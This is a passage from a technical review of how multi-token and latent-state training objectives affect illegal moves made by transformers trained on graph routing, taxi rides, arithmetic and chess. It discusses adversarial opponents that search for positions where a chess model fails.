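The merging also affected position. On random graphs, as training went from predicting one token to predicting four, the similarity between states with the same goal and the same next position rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The similarity between states with the same goal but different next positions, a control group, rose more, from 0.11 to 0.30, although the paper calls the increases in its control groups minor. On street graphs, the similarity in this control group rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. If the model is less able to distinguish positions, it may make illegal moves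 for the same reason as the taxi model, without being specifically drawn toward the goal.

### Illegal shortcut probability

To test the effect on legality, Zhong and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on two kinds of 100-node graph: random graphs, in which each possible edge had a 4% chance of being present, and graphs that imitated a street network. The data gave a start and a goal, followed by the differences between node numbers along the route, so a move from node 12 to node 19 was written "+7". The models therefore had to compute their position by adding up the moves, and they found valid routes about 97% of the time.

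Each of the 10,000 test cases has two candidate moves, one legal and one illegal, and a future token that both share within two to four steps. The illegal shortcut probability is the probability the model gives to the illegal candidate. It covers only one illegal move per case, so Zhong and colleagues also report the total probability of all legal moves.

| Tokens predicted | Illegal shortcut, random graph | All legal moves, random graph | Illegal shortcut, street graph | All legal moves, street graph |
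|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000027 | 0.995 | 0.000022 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.000042 | 0.994 | 0.000049 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.000078 | 0.992 | 0.000073 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.000104 | 0.985 | 0.000133 | 0.989 |

Four-token training makes the chosen shortcut about four times as likely on the random graph and six times as likely on the street graph, but its probability is still only about one in 10,000. The total probability of an illegal move matters more in practice. It rises from 0.5% to 1.5% per step on the random graph and from 0.2% to 1.1% on the street graph. This is a substantial change for a model that samples its moves, because one illegal step makes the whole route invalid.

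It is less clear that a shared future causes most of the increase. On the random graph, the total illegal probability triples while the chosen shortcut's probability quadruples, so most of the rise could come from a general loss of accuracy in predicting the next step.

A rough calculation supports this. With 100 nodes there are 198 possible differences, and on average about 4 of them are legal. For one-token training, an even split of the 0.5% illegal probability over the other 194 would give each about 0.000026, almost exactly the measured figure. For four-token training, an even share of the 1.5% would be 0.000077, and the measured figure is about a third higher. For three-token training, the measured figure is nearly twice the even share.

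Multi-token training seems to favour illegal moves that share future tokens with the legal one, but a general increase in illegal moves accounts for much of the change on this graph. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the losses for later tokens compete with next-step prediction. Measuring the probability of illegal moves that share no future token with the legal one would separate the two effects.

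In this format, the shared future token is also less closely tied to the goal. It is a difference such as "+7", which can occur in many parts of the graph, so two moves that share it don't necessarily lead to the same place. The measure therefore tests coupling through shared tokens, but doesn't show directly that the model skips steps to reach its destination sooner.

### Better plans with more false edges

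Under the additive score from *ALPINE*, the same training can improve planning and damage legality. Suppose node *k* has an edge to *k*′, and *k*′ comes two steps after the current node *i* on a training path to target *t*. While the model underestimates *k*′, the two-step loss raises both the reachability entry *V*(*t*, *k*) and the adjacency entry *M*(*i*, *k*). Raising *V*(*t*, *k*) is always correct, because *k* leads to *t* through *k*′, but raising *M*(*i*, *k*) is correct only if there is an edge from *i* to *k*.

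The two-step loss can therefore teach the model chains that next-token training misses. Suppose A has an edge to C, and C is two steps into a training path to Goal. The loss can then teach the model that A leads to Goal, even if no training path shows it. But if the path reached C from a node with no edge to A, the same update would also strengthen a false edge from that node to A.

In the trained weights, the correct changes are much larger than the false ones. *Understanding and Enhancing* reports averages for a simplified two-token model. In its adjacency table, real edges average 2.57, the false edges that the two-step loss can teach average 0.13, and other entries average −0.11. The false edges are more than two points below the real edges but about a quarter of a point above other non-edges, which makes a false step about 1.3 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

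The two-step loss can teach some true reachability relations that no training path shows. These have an average weight of 0.61 in the reachability table, against −1.21 for nodes that can't reach the target. Because of this 1.8-point difference, a useful neighbour gains far more from its new reachability entry than a false edge gains in the adjacency table. Illegal nodes that lead to the target can gain reachability too, but they still lack the high adjacency weight of a real edge.

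Later experiments by Zhong and colleagues show how the balance shifts as the number of tokens predicted ahead grows. They generated new graphs, trained models on half of the reachable pairs and tested them on the rest. The table separates routes with an illegal step, which they call disconnected, from routes that ended at the wrong node.

| Tokens predicted | Success, random graph | Illegal step, random graph | Wrong end, random graph | Success, street graph | Illegal step, street graph | Wrong end, street graph |
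|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 96.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 97.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 96.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 95.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

On the random graph, two-token training produces slightly more illegal routes and slightly fewer that end in the wrong place. The two changes nearly cancel, and a net gain of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. With four tokens, illegal routes are half as common again as with one, and success falls by four points. Multi-token training doesn't improve planning in general, then. Its advantage is clearest when the model has to work out connections that the training paths don't show, and it can disappear when the model has to predict too many tokens. (LSE-MTP, the correction that Zhong and colleagues propose, adds training on hidden states.)

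The two-token result on the street graph is harder to explain. The illegal shortcut probability more than doubled, from 0.000022 to 0.000057, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.998. Yet the share of routes with an illegal step fell from 2.6% to 1.7%.

The averages may not show where the errors occur. In the taxi model, most of the illegal turns came from a small group of states late in a ride and far from the goal. If the street-graph failures are similarly concentrated, two-token training could make illegal moves slightly more likely at thousands of positions where the model still chooses correctly, while fixing a few positions where it used to choose an illegal move.

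## Training on hidden states as well as tokens

The multi-token loss can strengthen a false edge because its targets are tokens, which don't specify the steps in between. Two methods add a second target, the hidden state the model computes at the later position. Under teacher forcing, the model has read the correct path up to that position, so this hidden state can also carry information about the steps in between.

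Two routes in different parts of a graph can both contain the move "+7" two steps ahead. The token targets for that step are identical, but the hidden states should differ because the routes continue differently.

However, a hidden state doesn't have to record the steps. In the example graph, when Goal is the destination, C and D are both followed by a move to Goal and the end of the path. A model can therefore give both positions the same hidden state without hurting its later predictions. If it does, it can't learn from the new training target that A leads to C and not to D, and has to learn this from the ordinary next-token loss.

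### Belief states

Both methods aim to turn the hidden state into a belief state. Formally, *b*ₙ is a belief state for the tokens so far if it predicts the future as well as they do:

*P*(*u*ₙ₊₁, *u*ₙ₊₂, … | *b*ₙ) = *P*(*u*ₙ₊₁, *u*ₙ₊₂, … | *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

For a taxi that always takes the shortest route, the current intersection and the destination are enough for a belief state. The definition sets only a minimum, so a complete list of past turns also qualifies, and two routes to the same intersection can have different belief states.

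Teoh and colleagues point out that next-token training doesn't guarantee belief states. The model can always attend to earlier tokens, so the hidden state at one position can omit information needed ten moves later. Belief states can still form without an extra training signal. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Their final layers encoded roughly the correct probability of each state, given the symbols so far.

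### LSE-MTP

Zhong and colleagues call their method latent semantic enhancement, or LSE-MTP. The model predicts *K* tokens from position *n*, where its hidden state is *h*ₙ. For each distance *k* from 2 to *K*, a linear layer turns *h*ₙ into *ĥ*ₖ, a prediction of the hidden state from which the model will later predict *u*ₙ₊ₖ. For *k* = 1, *ĥ*₁ is *h*ₙ itself. The loss is

*L* = *L*(tokens) + 0.1 *L*(latent) + 0.1 *L*(semantic)

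with these three terms, each averaged over positions:

- *L*(tokens) = −Σₖ log *p*(*u*ₙ₊ₖ | *ĥ*ₖ), for *k* from 1 to *K*. This is the ordinary multi-token loss.
- *L*(latent) = Σₖ ‖*ĥ*ₖ − *h*ₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖², for *k* from 2 to *K*. This is the squared distance to the hidden state that the model computes after reading the true path.
- *L*(semantic) = Σₖ ‖*ĥ*ₖ − *E*(*u*ₙ₊ₖ)‖², for *k* from 2 to *K*. This is the squared distance to the embedding of the target token, which this term doesn't update.

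After training, Zhong and colleagues discard the linear layers and the extra losses. Predicting four tokens slowed their training by 17%, and the two new terms slowed it very little further.

The model can reduce the latent term simply by making all hidden states alike, because training can move both the prediction and its target. The semantic term discourages this because different tokens have different embeddings. In two-token training on random graphs, with both weights at 0.3, the model found valid routes for 91.2% of test pairs. Without the semantic term, it found valid routes for 85.3%, and the average similarity between states with different goals and positions rose from 0.07 to 0.44.

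On street graphs this similarity reached 0.68 without the semantic term, yet the model still found 97.3% of the routes, about as many as with plain two-token training. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost information. For example, adding the same constant vector to every hidden state would raise the similarity without removing any information.

Another weakness is that the linear layer receives *h*ₙ but not the tokens between it and the later hidden state being predicted. If two routes are equally good, that later state could come from either. The prediction that minimizes expected squared distance is the average of the two possible states, which may not correspond to any real position.

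### Fewer illegal steps, but not always fewer broken routes

With four-token training, LSE-MTP lowers the probability of illegal shortcuts from 0.000104 to 0.000063 on the random graph and from 0.000133 to 0.000082 on the street graph. It also raises the total probability of legal moves from 0.985 to 0.990 on the random graph and from 0.989 to 0.994 on the street graph. These totals are still below those of one-token training, which are 0.995 on the random graph and 0.998 on the street graph.

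Most of the improvement from training on hidden states as well as tokens seems to be a general gain in next-step accuracy rather than an effect specific to shortcuts. On the random graph, the chosen shortcut became about 40% less likely, while the total probability of illegal moves fell by about a third.

Results for whole routes are more mixed. The table shows the share of routes with an illegal step in the earlier test on new graphs. With one-token training, the share was 6.0% on the random graph and 2.6% on the street graph.

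| Tokens predicted | Random, multi-token | Random, LSE-MTP | Street, multi-token | Street, LSE-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 7.4% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

On the street graph, every LSE-MTP model produced fewer routes with illegal steps than one-token training did. On the random graph, only the two-token LSE-MTP model did better than one-token training. With four tokens, LSE-MTP produced slightly more illegal routes there than plain multi-token training, even though it lowered the illegal shortcut probability by a third. There was a similar mismatch between these two measures for the two-token model on the street graph. Larger weights led to more illegal routes, and with both weights at 0.5, 11.2% of the four-token model's routes on the random graph had an illegal step.

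The hidden states may help explain the difference between the graphs. On the first pair of graphs, Zhong and colleagues compared states that shared a goal, and found that those with the same next position were more alike than those with different ones. Compared with plain four-token training, LSE-MTP widened this gap from 0.20 to 0.23 on the street graph but narrowed it from 0.14 to 0.12 on the random graph. These changes are small, but LSE-MTP seems to separate positions better only where it also prevents illegal steps.

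Zhong and colleagues trained 12-layer models on the shortest-path dataset of Manhattan taxi rides. Training with LSE-MTP to predict eight tokens raised the share of valid rides from 99.3% to 99.8%. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. Predicting eight tokens without the hidden-state terms accounted for more than half of that gain, reaching 71.6%. The hidden-state terms added the other 1.7 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 rides per model.

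For comparison, the much larger random-walk model of Vafa and colleagues completed 99% of its rides at the same detour rate.

### Next-latent prediction

Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, predicts the hidden state one step at a time and uses the token that led there. Teoh and colleagues train a small three-layer network *f* alongside the transformer. It takes the current hidden state and the true next token, and predicts how the hidden state will change:

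*ĥ*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *f*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

To look further ahead, they feed this prediction back into the network with the following true token, for up to *d* steps. The full loss is

*L* = *L*(next token) + λ₁ *L*(hidden) + λ₂ *L*(KL)

The hidden-state term is the average smooth L1 distance between predicted and actual hidden states over the *d* steps. This distance grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from the actual hidden state differ from those computed from the predicted one. In the taxi experiment, λ₁ was 1, λ₂ was 0.1 and *d* was 8.

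These extra losses treat the actual hidden state as fixed, so the model can't reduce them by moving the target toward the prediction. After training, the transformer works without the small network.

In the taxi task, this loss trains the model to track the taxi's position, and failures to do so caused most of the random-walk model's illegal turns. Predicting the hidden state after "NE" requires information about the current intersection and where its northeast street leads. If the hidden state no longer encodes the taxi's position, the prediction is harder, and the loss penalises that directly.

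### What the theory guarantees

Teoh and colleagues prove that *h*ₜ is a belief state if the next-token probabilities computed from it exactly match the true ones and the small network exactly predicts *h*ₜ₊₁ from *h*ₜ and the next token.

The proof works backward from the end of the sequence. The hidden state just before the last token predicts that token correctly, so it is a belief state. Suppose *h*ₜ₊₁ is a belief state. From *h*ₜ, the model can compute the probability of each next token and the hidden state that would follow it, which is enough to predict the rest of the sequence. So *h*ₜ is also a belief state. The proof needs only one-step prediction, and a larger *d* only adds training signal.

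The theorem has little bearing on illegal moves. The first condition already rules them out on sequences like the training data, because the true probability of an illegal move is zero. The second ensures that the hidden state contains whatever the model will need later. Neither condition covers legal sequences that the training data never produces, but soundness requires legal moves after those too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether NextLat helps after an unusual detour.

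### A better map with nearly the same behaviour

Teoh and colleagues trained four versions of their narrow random-walk taxi model. The "joint" version predicts several tokens and, like NextLat, uses the true tokens in between, but has no hidden-state target. The test pairs were at most 50 moves apart, and the detour test replaced 75% of the turns at random.

| Measurement | Next-token | Multi-token | Joint multi-token | NextLat |
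|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rides | 97.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 65% | 64% | 32% | 71% |
| Effective dimensions of the hidden state | 160 | 58 | 216 | 53 |
| Valid rides with detours | 85% | 95% | 87% | 95% |

NextLat is best or tied for best on every measure. But plain multi-token training achieves the same ten-point gain on the detour test without a hidden-state target, so this test gives no reason to prefer NextLat. NextLat's lead is clearer on compression, and the joint model's low compression score suggests that access to the intervening tokens doesn't explain that lead.

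Beckmann and colleagues later measured the released next-token and NextLat models themselves. They did not include the multi-token model.

| Measurement | Next-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Steps with a misread position | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Misreadings corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |
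| Stress rides without an illegal turn | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detour rides completed | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The NextLat model encodes the streets better than the next-token model and misreads its position less than half as often, yet it completes only slightly more rides. This may be because uncorrected misreadings are about equally common in both models, at about 0.05% of steps. That estimate is the rate of misreadings multiplied by the share that go uncorrected. It is rough, because the correction rate leaves out some rides that ended soon after a misreading, but it suggests that NextLat mostly prevents errors that the next-token model would have corrected anyway.

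The improvement in the map is also less certain than it looks in the first row. NextLat trains the model on almost exactly the prediction that the linear readouts make, so a high score is expected.

A second test gave the opposite result. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's feature into the hidden state, supplied a turn, and checked whether the feature for the correct next intersection was among the five that grew most. This happened for 39.7% of streets in the next-token model and only 17.5% in the NextLat model. Beckmann and colleagues trust the readout more than the insertion test, partly because the insertion test supplies only one earlier position, while the models normally use several.

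### Three detour tests

The detour scores in these studies are easy to misread, because each study ran a different test.

| Study | Training rides | Turns replaced | Next-token | Multi-token | With hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Shortest paths | 1%, random | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Random walks | 75%, random | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Random walks | 75%, least likely legal turn | 77.5% | not tested | 78.5% |

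The 95% for NextLat and the 73.3% for LSE-MTP don't show which method is better, because the NextLat model faced far more detours but had also learned from random walks. Only scores in the same row are comparable. Even the last two rows, which compare the same two models, one with NextLat and one without, show a gain of ten points in one row and one point in the other. The adversarial turns are harder, and Beckmann and colleagues didn't limit the test to destinations within 50 moves.

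### Arithmetic and longer sequences

NextLat also reduces an arithmetic version of the illegal shortcut. In this version of the Countdown number task, each solution has three equations. Most calculation errors occur in the last equation, where the model writes the target as the answer even though the calculation doesn't produce it. For example, a model with 70 and 3 left and a target of 23 might write "70 ÷ 3 = 23". With one extra step of prediction, NextLat's last equation was correct in 54.8% of problems, against 42.3% for the next best method.

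Overall accuracy was 33.1% with next-token training. Adding only the KL term raised it to 38.2%, adding only the hidden-state term raised it to 50.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.8%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the hidden-state term. Multi-token training nearly matched NextLat when it predicted eight extra tokens, with 57.3% against 58.7%.

In another experiment, the small network that NextLat normally discards tracked the order of five objects better than the transformer did. The models read a series of rearrangements and had to give the final order. Two-layer transformers trained on series of 12 rearrangements failed on series of 36. The small network, which started from the transformer's first hidden state and then updated it without the transformer, was right more than 95% of the time. Since taxi models make most of their illegal turns late in a ride, keeping this network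 to track the taxi's position might help. Teoh and colleagues use it during generation only to draft text faster.

### Larger models and rewards

No published study has tested legality in a large language model trained with either method. Teoh and colleagues, however, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 59.2% with NextLat and 58.8% with next-token training. NextLat's next-token predictions were slightly worse than those of next-token training, but better than those of multi-token training. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also adds the NextLat loss to a language model, with a prediction horizon of one step.

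Teoh (2026) reports in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* that large models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use multi-token prediction, and that leading developers still train the extra predictors on tokens from the actual text. Teoh proposes training them on the probabilities that the model itself assigns after reading the intervening tokens, a target between a token and a hidden state. In models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, this improved next-token prediction compared with standard multi-token training. Because the target includes the probability of each alternative, it might also discourage illegal steps, but Teoh evaluated it only on language, mathematics and code.

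A related loss, applied to multi-step predictions of hidden states, worked better in a video model than in control models. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much small differences between hidden states grow over 20 predicted steps. The loss cut the growth factor from 5.0 to 1.0 on videos of moving digits. It cut the factor only from 2.5 to 1.7 for a simulated pendulum, where the next state also depends on a chosen action, and didn't reduce it at all for balancing a pole on a cart. Route planning also involves chosen actions, so success on video is weak evidence that such a loss will keep a planner's position accurate.

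Zhong and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with reinforcement learning as a limitation of their study. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained small recurrent agents on tasks that required them to track a hidden state. In one task, an extra symbol revealed the state at 10% of steps. Training the agents to predict that symbol, in addition to earning rewards, raised their average reward from 0.90 to 0.93 on familiar cases and from 0.61 to 0.80 out of distribution.

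## Chess models trained on expert games, random games and sets of legal moves

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a strong player would seriously consider only a few of them, so expert games leave out most of what the rules allow. Players in these games almost never give away a queen for nothing, which is legal, and never move a bishop like a knight, which is illegal. In any one position, next-token prediction pushes the probability of both moves toward zero, so the model has to learn the difference from other positions, much as the taxi models did when they trained on shortest paths.

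With 500,000 training games each, Balogh and Jelasity's chess models moved legally 96.4% of the time after expert games and 96.3% after random games, each tested on its own kind of game. Earlier results had suggested that expert games teach the rules badly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a model of the board game Othello chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random ones. However, the championship dataset had only 132,921 games, while the random one had 16 million, as *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports. Karvonen trained a chess model on 16 million human games, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

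A model can learn which moves are good without learning which are legal. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on whole games but excluded replies to check from the loss. (A player in check must deal with the attack on the king immediately.) When in check, the model gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for a model trained on every move. But the legal reply it rated most probable was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

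Marosi and Antal then included the missing replies in the loss again. Training on the first million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model would need, moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check, without changing the ranking of the legal replies. The model apparently needs examples of replies to check to learn the rule, but not many.

### Small language models and the lure of checkmate

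An earlier study, Fauber's *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), suggested that models learn the goal of chess before its rules. Fauber fine-tuned two small language models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on positions from books about famous players. Each example listed the pieces on the board and gave White's next move as the answer, so the models didn't have to track the position. Before fine-tuning, neither model produced any legal moves in 1,000 positions.

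The larger model moved legally in 29% of ordinary positions when trained on 1,000 different examples, and in 36% when trained on 10,000. With a million examples it almost always moved legally, but memorization probably accounts for much of this. The full dataset of 10 million examples contained only about 80,000 different combinations of board and move, so most of the test positions had probably appeared in training.

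Fauber also tested the models on chess problems that White can solve by giving check or checkmate in one move. The table shows the larger model's results.

| Fine-tuning examples | Legal moves | Legal moves giving check or mate | Listed as illegal moves for check or mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 6% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 10% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12% | 40% |

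Fauber compares the models to children who grasp the aim of the game and suggest illegal moves to achieve it quickly, but the figures don't establish that the models' illegal moves were shortcuts of this kind. The second and last columns add up to almost exactly 100% in every row, so the last column seems to count every illegal move, whether or not it would have given check. Even after a million examples, only a fifth of the legal moves gave check or mate, although every problem had such a solution and a model that had learned the goal first should have found it more often.

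The examples in this table didn't mention checkmate. Fauber got nearly the same results with a prompt that named it as the goal, which at least shows that the instruction didn't cause the illegal moves.

### Four ways to train on the same games

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models using six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets consist of random legal games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The other three have 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish plays White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The researchers removed games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

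Each model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Its only input is the list of moves, so it has to infer the board position from them. A move such as "e2e4" consists of two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination.

The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the legal-distribution objective, replaces the single correct token with a target probability *q* for every legal one. The loss at each position is

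−Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*. The target is uniform over the squares of all pieces that can move, and then over the squares that the chosen piece can reach. At the start of a game, White can move eight pawns and two knights, so each of their squares has a target of 0.1. After "e2", the squares e3 and e4 each have a target of 0.5. A bad legal move and an illegal one now have different targets, but the researchers need a program that knows the rules to supply them.

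*CHSM8* (2026), a report on another chess transformer, describes masking illegal moves during training, which leaves them out of the calculation. With no penalty on illegal moves, the model never learned to suppress them itself.

The last two objectives are the first two with a board-state probe added. The probe is a linear classifier on the model's last layer that predicts, for each of the 64 squares, whether it is empty or which of the 12 kinds of piece is on it. Joint training minimises the sum of the probe's loss and the move-prediction loss.

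### An opponent that plays for an illegal reply

To look for failures of soundness, Balogh and Jelasity had each model play Black against an opponent that makes only legal moves. Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data, and the model used greedy decoding. Let *s* be the moves so far and *P* the model's probabilities. On each turn, the opponent chooses the legal move *a* with the highest score *f*(*a*). The researchers compared five opponents:

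- The **illegal-move search** uses *f*(*a*) = max *P*(*b* | *s*, *a*), where the maximum is over all illegal replies *b*. It tries each of its legal moves and picks the one after which some illegal reply is most probable.
- The **board-error search** uses *f*(*a*) = *L*_B(*s*, *a*), the probe's loss after the move. It tries to make the probe misread the board.
- The **adversarial detour**, taken from Vafa and colleagues, uses *f*(*a*) = −*P*(*a* | *s*). It plays the legal move that the model considers least likely.
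- The **model's favourite** uses *f*(*a*) = *P*(*a* | *s*). In effect the model plays both sides, with any illegal moves by White corrected.
- The **random opponent** ignores the model and picks any legal move.

Suppose the opponent has two legal moves. The model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.2 after the first move and 0.05 after the second, so the illegal-move search plays the first. If the model still replies with a legal move, the search repeats on the next turn.

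The table gives failure rates, as a share of games, for two of the next-token models. For the model trained on human games, it also shows results with random legal openings in place of the familiar ones.

| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million human games, familiar opening | Human games, 20 random opening moves | Human games, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 97% | about 39% | 67% | 86% |
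| Board-error search | 54% | about 6% | 8% | 25% |
| Adversarial detour | 52% | about 7% | 17% | 37% |
| Model's favourite | 17% | 29% | 20% | 35% |
| Random | 67% | 11% | 24% | 50% |

The model trained on 10 million random games moved legally 99.86% of the time on test games. Against the illegal-move search, it averaged about 26 replies per game and made an illegal move in 97% of games. At its test-game rate, it would have done so in fewer than 4% of games of that length, so the search must have found positions that the test games rarely reach.

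A model fails if it makes an illegal move or declares the game over too soon. Against the illegal-move search, the model trained on random games made an illegal move in 45% of games and ended the game wrongly in 50%. In the human data, 70% of games end early, mostly because a player resigns or both agree to a draw. When the model trained on these games faced an opponent that played the moves the model ranked highest, it ended 21% of games too soon and made an illegal move in 3%. Many of these early endings may imitate resignation.

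Neither player in the random games was trying to win, so a tendency to play for a win can't explain the illegal moves of the model trained on them. That model must have learned some rules incorrectly or lost track of the board.

The model trained on human games seems much less likely to make illegal moves in familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it steers games toward familiar positions, where it concentrates its probability on a few good moves. The model would then choose an illegal move only if it gave that move a higher probability than the strongest of these. By contrast, if ten legal starting squares were equally likely, an illegal one would need only slightly more than 9% to be chosen.

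Random openings remove much of this protection, and so does changing the decoding rule. When the model sampled from its four most probable tokens, the illegal-move search succeeded in 65% of games even after familiar openings. Against the greedy model, the search succeeded in 48% of games when it added up the probabilities of all illegal replies, compared with 39% when it used only the largest.

### Wrong rule or wrong board

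Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven types. Only two clearly show that a model represents the board incorrectly: moving a piece from an empty square and moving one of the opponent's pieces. The most common failures included moving a piece that was blocked or couldn't answer a check, and a mixed group of errors such as jumping over pieces or moving a king next to the other king. These could come from getting the rules wrong or from misplacing a single piece. The illegal-move search caused more of these ambiguous errors than the other opponents did.

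Models trained on random games or with the legal-distribution objective had the most difficulty with king moves, while next-token models trained on large collections of expert games had difficulty with pawn moves.

For comparison, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer that is given the board position. Its training data contained about 525 million positions, each paired only with the move Stockfish rated best. The model moved legally in all 1,000 ordinary test positions. It was also tested on unfamiliar kinds of position, including some deliberately removed from training, such as those with three white queens. For most of these kinds, it moved legally in 96% to 99.6% of positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it did so in 90%.

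A model can therefore learn most of the rules from expert data, even when the data shows only one move per position. This suggests that losing track of the board is a plausible cause of many failures in the models that see only a move list. The comparison is loose, though, because Mészáros and colleagues used a larger model and no opponent searched for positions where it would fail.

### Why the legal-distribution objective looks worse

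Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the legal-distribution objective is better for learning the rules, but their failure rates seem to show the opposite. The lengths in the table are averages that exclude the ten opening moves.

| Training games | Opponent | Next-token: failures | Next-token: length | Legal-distribution: failures | Legal-distribution: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | Illegal-move search | 99.6% | 21 | 99.9% | 19 |
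| 2 million random | Illegal-move search | 99.9% | 28 | 100% | 35 |
| 10 million random | Illegal-move search | 97.2% | 52 | 99.2% | 81 |
| 10 million random | Random | 67.3% | 107 | 87.4% | 131 |
| 16 million human | Random | 10.7% | 50 | 91.4% | 132 |

The benefit appears in the first three rows, where nearly all games end in failure and game length therefore measures how long the model plays before failing. The legal-distribution objective makes no useful difference with 500,000 training games, but with 10 million it makes the model last more than 50% longer.

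Games in the last row can be short even when the model rarely fails. The next-token model failed in only 11% of games, yet the average game lasted just 50 moves. Most of the games must have ended under the rules of chess, probably because a model trained on human play can checkmate an opponent that moves at random. The legal-distribution model is not trained to prefer winning moves, so its games last longer.

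Balogh and Jelasity's move-by-move curves show that many models, especially those trained on large datasets with the legal-distribution objective, suddenly become very unreliable once a game passes 150 moves. No training game was longer than that. The models use GPT-2's design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, so the vectors for later positions got no training. A sound model would still have to play legally beyond that point, but this failure is different from misunderstanding how the pieces move.

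The appendices support this reading but leave most of one model's failures unexplained. Against the random opponent, the legal-distribution model trained on 10 million random games failed in 87% of games. Illegal moves account for only 6 percentage points of that, and wrong endings for another 6. The rest may be malformed output after the length limit, such as a move without a starting square. If so, the legal-distribution objective cut the other failures by more than half, from 26 points for the next-token model to 12.

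On human games, the same count was lower for next-token training, at 7% of games against 17% for the legal-distribution model. But the legal-distribution model's games were more than twice as long, so the two models failed at about the same rate per move. On ordinary test games, which stay within the length limit, the legal-distribution objective cut illegal moves from 0.15% to 0.02% for models trained on human games. The rate hardly changed for models trained on 10 million random games.

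The length limit may not explain all the errors. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with the LLaMA design, which encodes token positions differently. Those models could play legally beyond move 150, particularly after legal-distribution training, but most of their errors came before that move. The illegal-move search still beat every legal-distribution model in at least 99% of games.

### An accurate board that the model may not use

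Joint training gave the models a nearly perfect readout of the board. In the next-token model trained on human games, a probe trained afterwards identified 97% of squares correctly, but many of those were empty. The probe was right on 92% of the squares where there was a piece or it predicted one. Joint training raised both figures above 99.9%.

Joint training with the probe barely changed the model's share of legal moves on test games, which was 99.83% with the probe and 99.85% without it. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move search succeeded 98% of the time with joint training and 97% without it.

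Balogh and Jelasity call the effect negligible, but after 60 random opening moves, joint training reduced the human-game model's failures from 86% to 80% against the illegal-move search and from 50% to 34% against the random opponent. With 1,000 games per test, the second reduction is too large to be sampling error, although another training run might not reproduce it.

The researchers compared the gradients of the two losses at the last layer to see whether move prediction depends on the board readout. The gradients were almost perpendicular, so changing the layer to improve one prediction would do little for the other. When the board-error search provoked illegal moves from the jointly trained human-game model, 98% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the last layer.

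The probe's location may explain this. The last layer feeds both the probe and the move prediction directly, so no later layer can use the board to work out which moves are legal. The probe's loss trains the earlier layers to compute the board but does not make them use it to choose a move.

Earlier evidence that models use such boards comes from editing them. *Emergent World Representations* reports that changing the board inside an Othello model changed its moves to match. Karvonen did the same in chess by choosing a piece the model was about to move and subtracting the direction for that piece from the hidden state. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%.

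Part of that increase could come simply from making moves by the deleted piece less likely. But the edited model also began to move other pieces onto the square that now seemed empty. This helps explain why its share of legal moves on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85%, and it suggests that the model uses the board representation.

Both findings can be right. Karvonen's probes worked best in the middle and later layers, at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, where subsequent layers can still use the result. Karvonen also labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours", while Balogh and Jelasity labelled them white or black. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) remeasured the Othello model and found that a linear probe with relative labels reached 99% accuracy, which was the strongest evidence for an internal board. Balogh and Jelasity's probes were also accurate, but they may have read a different representation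 from the one the model uses to choose moves.

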